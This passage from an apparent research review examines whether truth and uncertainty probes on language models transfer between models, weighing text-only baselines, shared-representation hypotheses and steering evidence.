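*How High Is 0.6?* uses a text-only baseline as a floor for judging published probes. The baseline is a classifier trained on counts of short sequences of words and letters. The probe's score falls somewhere between this floor and the highest possible score:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

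The ceiling for truth probes is an accuracy of 1 because the true label is fixed. A probe that scores 0.90 when the floor is 0.80 achieves only half of the possible improvement over the floor.

Baseline accuracy can be very high within a single dataset. On Marks and Tegmark's statements that one number is larger than another, word counts alone gave an accuracy of 0.99. Even a nearly perfect probe on this dataset would therefore be little evidence of whether a model represents truth.

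Testing on a different dataset makes most wording cues useless. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about larger and smaller numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish-to-English translations. Wording alone scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the probes on Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B both scored 0.97. The probes closed 94% of the gap between the wording score and a perfect score, so wording explains almost none of this transfer.

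The opposite happened with probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is false, but it becomes true when "smaller" replaces "larger." A classifier that has learned which numbers in which position make a statement true will therefore be wrong every time, and the floor was 0.00. The 13B model's probe scored 0.07, so it may have relied on much the same cue. The 70B model's probe scored 0.55, well above the floor but barely better than guessing.

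A probe can beat a text-only baseline without detecting truth. On statements about cities, the baseline scored near chance, but a probe that detects only which places are associated with each other would also beat it. The probe therefore still needs to be tested on negated statements.

### When only the dataset's cues cross over

A probe that scores well on a new model may have carried over only the cues of its training dataset. On the pooled RAGTruth responses, a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.795. If a probe moved to Llama-2-7B from another model could only recognize prompts with JSON data, it would still score about 0.71 and keep 72% of the above-chance performance of Llama's own probe. Anchors and adapters could both carry this cue, because any model is likely to represent such an obvious feature of the prompt.

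Testing on a new task as well as a new model helps reveal the problem. Suppose that a probe gives these AUROCs:

| | Training task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| New model | 0.82 | 0.62 |

On both tasks, the probe keeps 80% of its above-chance performance on the source model when it is moved to the new model. The general part of the signal therefore transfers between models just as well as the signal overall, and the main weakness is the change of task. If the bottom-right score were 0.51 instead, the probe would keep only 7% on the new task, and most of the signal that transferred between models would be specific to the training data.

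## What transfer does and does not show about shared representations

A transferred probe can succeed without detecting truth, for example by recognizing prompts with JSON data. Other possible explanations for its success depend on what the experiment moved between models, what it took from the new model, and what label the probe predicted. In the table, a "common" label is the same for every model, such as whether a statement is true, while a "specific" label depends on the model, such as whether its own answer is right.

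| Study | What moved | Shared weights? | Label | Taken from the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Truth probe, unchanged | Yes | Common | Nothing | About as accurate as the target's own probe |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truth probe, through a linear map | No | Common | Activations on neutral sentences | Kept 81% to 91% of above-chance performance |
| Bakker and Louizos | Correct-option probe on anchor angles | No | Common | Activations on anchors | Kept 91% on average, but 59% on two-option TruthfulQA |
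| Obeso and colleagues | Only the text of answers | No | Common | Text | AUROC usually within 0.04 of the same-model score |
| Wu and Wei | Only the training recipe | No | Common | Up to a million labels | Error fell with model size in all five families |
| Bakker and Louizos | Math-error probe on anchor angles | No | Specific | Activations on anchors | Kept 88%, but near chance on GPT-OSS-20B |
| Wang and colleagues | Question probe, adapted | No | Specific | Activations without labels | Worked well, especially between models of similar size |
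| Sudakov and colleagues | Question probe, through a map of several layers | No | Specific | Activations on general instructions | AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 |
| Bar-Shalom and colleagues | Frozen ACT-ViT backbone | No | Specific | 10,000 labels | AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.844 from scratch |
| Goldshtein and colleagues | Detector on output probabilities and tokens | No | Specific | Nothing | Kept 64%; beat plain confidence in 17 of 18 transfers |
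| *CHORD* | Detector on activations and their relations | No | Specific | Nothing | AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.715 for the best untrained method |

The specific labels record only whether the model was right, so none of them measures uncertainty itself. The semantic entropy probes tested in *CHORD* do measure uncertainty, but mismatched coordinates alone could explain why they failed on other models. The evidence about truth is therefore more direct than the evidence about uncertainty.

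### Four explanations for transfer

Inherited weights are the simplest explanation for probe transfer. If they were responsible, a probe would work unchanged on a fine-tuned descendant, lose accuracy when fine-tuning shifted the activations, and fail on an unrelated model of the same shape. All three happened in tests of Du and colleagues' truth probes, Duan's safety probes, and probe weights copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But inheritance can't explain transfer between different developers' models through anchors or maps. Transfer through inheritance also doesn't show what a probe detects, because a descendant would inherit a direction for topic or writing style as easily as one for truth.

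Models may also simply have learned many of the same facts, which doesn't require shared directions. In that case, one model could be used to check another's text, larger models should usually do this better, and new probes should work on most capable models. The results of Obeso and colleagues and of Wu and Wei fit these predictions.

Sadeghi and Becker's result is harder to explain by shared knowledge alone. A map fitted on neutral sentences could transfer their truth probe only if the two models share at least part of what the probe measures. What they share could be truth or something related to it, such as how expected a sentence is.

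Another possibility is that the models respond to the same cues in the text or find the same questions hard. If so, a text-only classifier should do nearly as well as a transferred probe, and the probe should do no better than chance on questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. This explanation fits the results on specific labels. Wikipedia page popularity accounted for most of the above-chance performance of question probes on three of four models, and using a model's own activations instead of another's helped only slightly where the models differed.

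If the cues were specific to one dataset, transfer should also fail when the dataset changes. Bakker and Louizos tested this by changing the model and the dataset together. On the same model, anchor probes trained on one trivia dataset predicted the correct option in the others with an average AUROC of 0.870. Selected probes scored 0.861 when the model changed too, a drop of only 0.009. For transfer from competition math to grade-school math, the AUROC was 0.753 on the same model and 0.705 on a new one. A standard probe on raw activations scored only 0.630 on grade-school math, even on the same model.

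These results are evidence against the probes relying on narrow dataset cues, but not against their relying on broader ones. All the trivia datasets were multiple-choice, so a probe that detected which option the model was about to choose would still work after both changes. Signs that a math problem is difficult may also be similar in the two math datasets, so a probe that relied on them could also transfer.

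The most interesting explanation for transfer is that models represent truth, or their own uncertainty, in similar ways. If they represent truth similarly, a probe transferred without target labels should work on new topics and negated statements, beat a text-only baseline, and still identify the truth when the target model answers wrongly. Sadeghi and Becker's maps are the best evidence in the table for this explanation. The weak transfer on TruthfulQA is evidence against a strong version of it, at least for the correct-option probes, because the target models often chose the wrong option there and probes from other models often failed when they did.

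If two models share a representation of uncertainty, a probe trained on model A and applied to model B's activations should predict B's errors, not A's, on questions where their errors differ. None of the table's results for specific labels reports these questions separately. A stricter test would be to fine-tune B on new facts and then ask about them. The wording of the questions would stay the same, so a probe that detects difficulty would give the same scores as before, while a probe that detects B's uncertainty should give lower ones. Without such tests, shared difficulty explains most of the transfer of error probes at least as well as a shared representation of uncertainty does.

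### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more generally that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here, images and text are the shadows of the world that produced them.

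Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Neural networks also tend toward simple solutions, which further narrows the possibilities.

Since different models use different coordinates, Huh and colleagues compare how each model relates examples to one another. If f(x) is a model's activation for example x, the similarity of two examples is

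K(i, j) = f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ)

The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the fraction of an example's k most similar examples that are the same in both models, averaged over all examples. For a vision model and a language model, the examples are pictures paired with their captions. If a picture of a harbor and its caption have three of their ten nearest neighbors in common, the score for that pair is 0.3.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely. But the highest score between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that even the best-matched models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbors. The agreement is still real, since chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, with ten neighbors and 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether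 the remaining gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealized world. In it, models learn to tell whether two observations a and b tend to occur close together, and the best representation satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

The logarithm measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance, and c is a constant. A model of images and a model of text would reach the same similarities if each observation preserved all the information about the underlying event. Real captions leave out some of that information, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions matched images better.

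This idealized result doesn't imply that models share a truth direction. "Sydney," "Australia" and "capital" often occur together, so a model could learn these statistics perfectly without marking "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false. Huh and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may decrease as models converge on a more accurate picture of the world, but models could make fewer errors without representing those errors in the same way.

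The hypothesis has even less bearing on uncertainty. The capital of Australia is a fact about the world that every model could learn, but a model's uncertainty about it depends on that model's training. Two models could represent cities in the same way and still be unsure about different ones.

### The Aristotelian reply

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of examples, not just the nearest neighbors. It gives positive scores even to unrelated activations, and these scores rise with the models' width. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models provide more comparisons, so their best match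 will be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the examples so that captions no longer belong to their images, then repeat the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance would exceed only about 5% of the time. If the original score s is above the threshold, the calibrated score is

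(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is 0. For example, a score of 0.40 looks considerable, but if τ is 0.30, the calibrated score is only 0.14.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on very similar examples showed no agreement after calibration. More capable language models therefore seem to agree more with vision models on which examples are close together, but not on how close they are.

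Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's writing on relations between things, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbor, but they can agree on neighbors and still differ on distances.

Subtracting the chance level can hide a real trend, because the chance level for the best match over all layers depends on how many dimensions a model effectively uses (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle*). For the original LLaMA models, this correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers, using the same preprocessing as Huh and colleagues, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that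 convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question.

Researchers agree more widely that matching exact distances is a demanding standard. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the trend toward convergence weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. This matters for anchor probes, which use angles and so need more than matching neighbors, though they don't need every angle to match. Gröger and colleagues mainly compared vision models with language models, and two language models may well have more in common.

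### Similar distances without a shared truth variable

Two models can agree very closely on the distances between statements without sharing a representation of truth. Suppose each model places four statements using two coordinates. The first coordinate represents topic in both models, but the second represents truth in model A and sentence length in model B.

| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
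| True, geography, long | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| False, geography, short | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| True, chemistry, short | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| False, chemistry, long | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

In both models, each statement's nearest neighbor is the other statement on the same topic, so the nearest-neighbor score is perfect for k = 1. CKA is 0.9999. But a truth probe from A, with w = (0, 1), has an AUROC of 0.5 on B, and no linear probe on B can separate these true and false statements. Topic accounts for nearly all the distance between statements, so the difference in the other coordinate barely affects either similarity score.

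Two models, A and B, can have matching neighbors even if A's truth direction has no counterpart in B. Only an exact match of all the distances between activations would rule this out, because B's activations would then be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of A's. Two models may also have matching truth directions but different neighbors if they organize topics differently. This may be why Bakker and Louizos found that agreement between anchor angles predicted transfer poorly.

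*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between similarity and alignment. Two models' representations are similar if the same inputs are neighbors in both, and aligned if they use the same coordinates, so that a probe trained on one works on the other without refitting. The researchers trained small transformers separately on artificial languages with different vocabularies but some shared abstract grammar rules. The transformers still developed similar neighborhoods in their middle layers. The languages don't describe any world, so their sentences are neither true nor false. Similar representations can therefore come entirely from shared structure in the training data.

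Human text is another source of shared structure. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept much of the evidence for a common geometry but reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. The geometry could instead come from the training algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. If so, models could agree because they learned from the same human text, including its mistakes.

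Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an argument by Jerry Fodor to the Platonic hypothesis. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone doesn't show whether the state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses, and neither would finding the same state in a second brain. Landau and Keren argue that one also has to know how the rest of the system uses the state.

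### What a truth probe may be detecting

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised this problem for truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. At the last layer, accuracy was 83% on scientific statements but 41% on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53%.

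*Truth is Universal* has since shown that better training data solves much of the problem with negation. But Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that doesn't depend on negation. Researchers can train and test a probe only on statements whose truth they know. Such statements are usually also widely believed, easy to check online, and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties could score nearly as well as one that detected truth.

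More varied data can separate truth from some of these properties, but not all, because researchers can't reliably label disputed statements. Methods that don't use labels have the same problem. Contrast-consistent search relies on the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to 1, but scores for "true and commonly believed" can also add up to 1, if the negation's score is the probability that the original statement is false or not commonly believed.

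Transfer between models does not show that a probe detects truth rather than common belief. Models trained on similar text could all represent what people commonly believe, and a probe for common belief would then transfer as well as a probe for truth. The correct-option probes transferred worst on TruthfulQA, where truth and common belief often differ. A shared representation of common belief would explain this result, but so would probes that detect which option the target model would choose.

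For uncertainty, the objection is that a probe could learn that a certain pattern of activations usually leads to errors, even if that pattern makes the model more confident. This would resemble Levinstein and Herrmann's example of someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what he believes. The probes of Tan and colleagues may have learned such a pattern, since they detected mistakes about which the model's sampled answers showed no uncertainty.

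### What steering adds

Levinstein and Herrmann adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

Steering can test the second condition. Du and colleagues used the base model's truth direction to flip an Instruct model's judgments of true and false statements, and it worked about as well as the Instruct model's own direction. This is good evidence against the worry that the probe detects only a by-product of the text. Some evidence also supports the third condition. After Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on false documents, its answers and its truth probe both became worse at separating real entities from fictional ones.

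However, steering doesn't show that the direction represents truth. If a model's answers depend partly on whether people commonly believe a statement, changing a direction for common belief would also change those answers. Successful detection doesn't guarantee successful steering either. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, a general truth direction detected many kinds of falsehood, but steering along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers.

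The experiment of Du and colleagues is also weak evidence about unrelated models. The Instruct model inherited both the direction and the later layers that respond to it, so it's not surprising that the same change had the same effect. To test an unrelated model, researchers could translate the direction with a map fitted on neutral text, add it to the target's activations, and compare its effect with those of the target's own truth direction and of random directions. This seems feasible, since Bakker and Louizos cite work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) that used learned maps to transfer changes in activations between models. Gorbett and Jana's hybrids are a partial precedent too, because Qwen's final activations still produced mostly correct answers through Llama's output layer. But that result only shows that the two models represent the next word similarly, and they could still represent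 truth differently.

In causal tests within single models, Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" direction increased abstentions mainly on questions where a model's errors varied. It therefore seems to affect how models act on uncertainty, not how they recognize falsehood. The direction may lose this effect even in a fine-tuned descendant, because post-training seems to change confidence and refusal more than it changes the truth direction.
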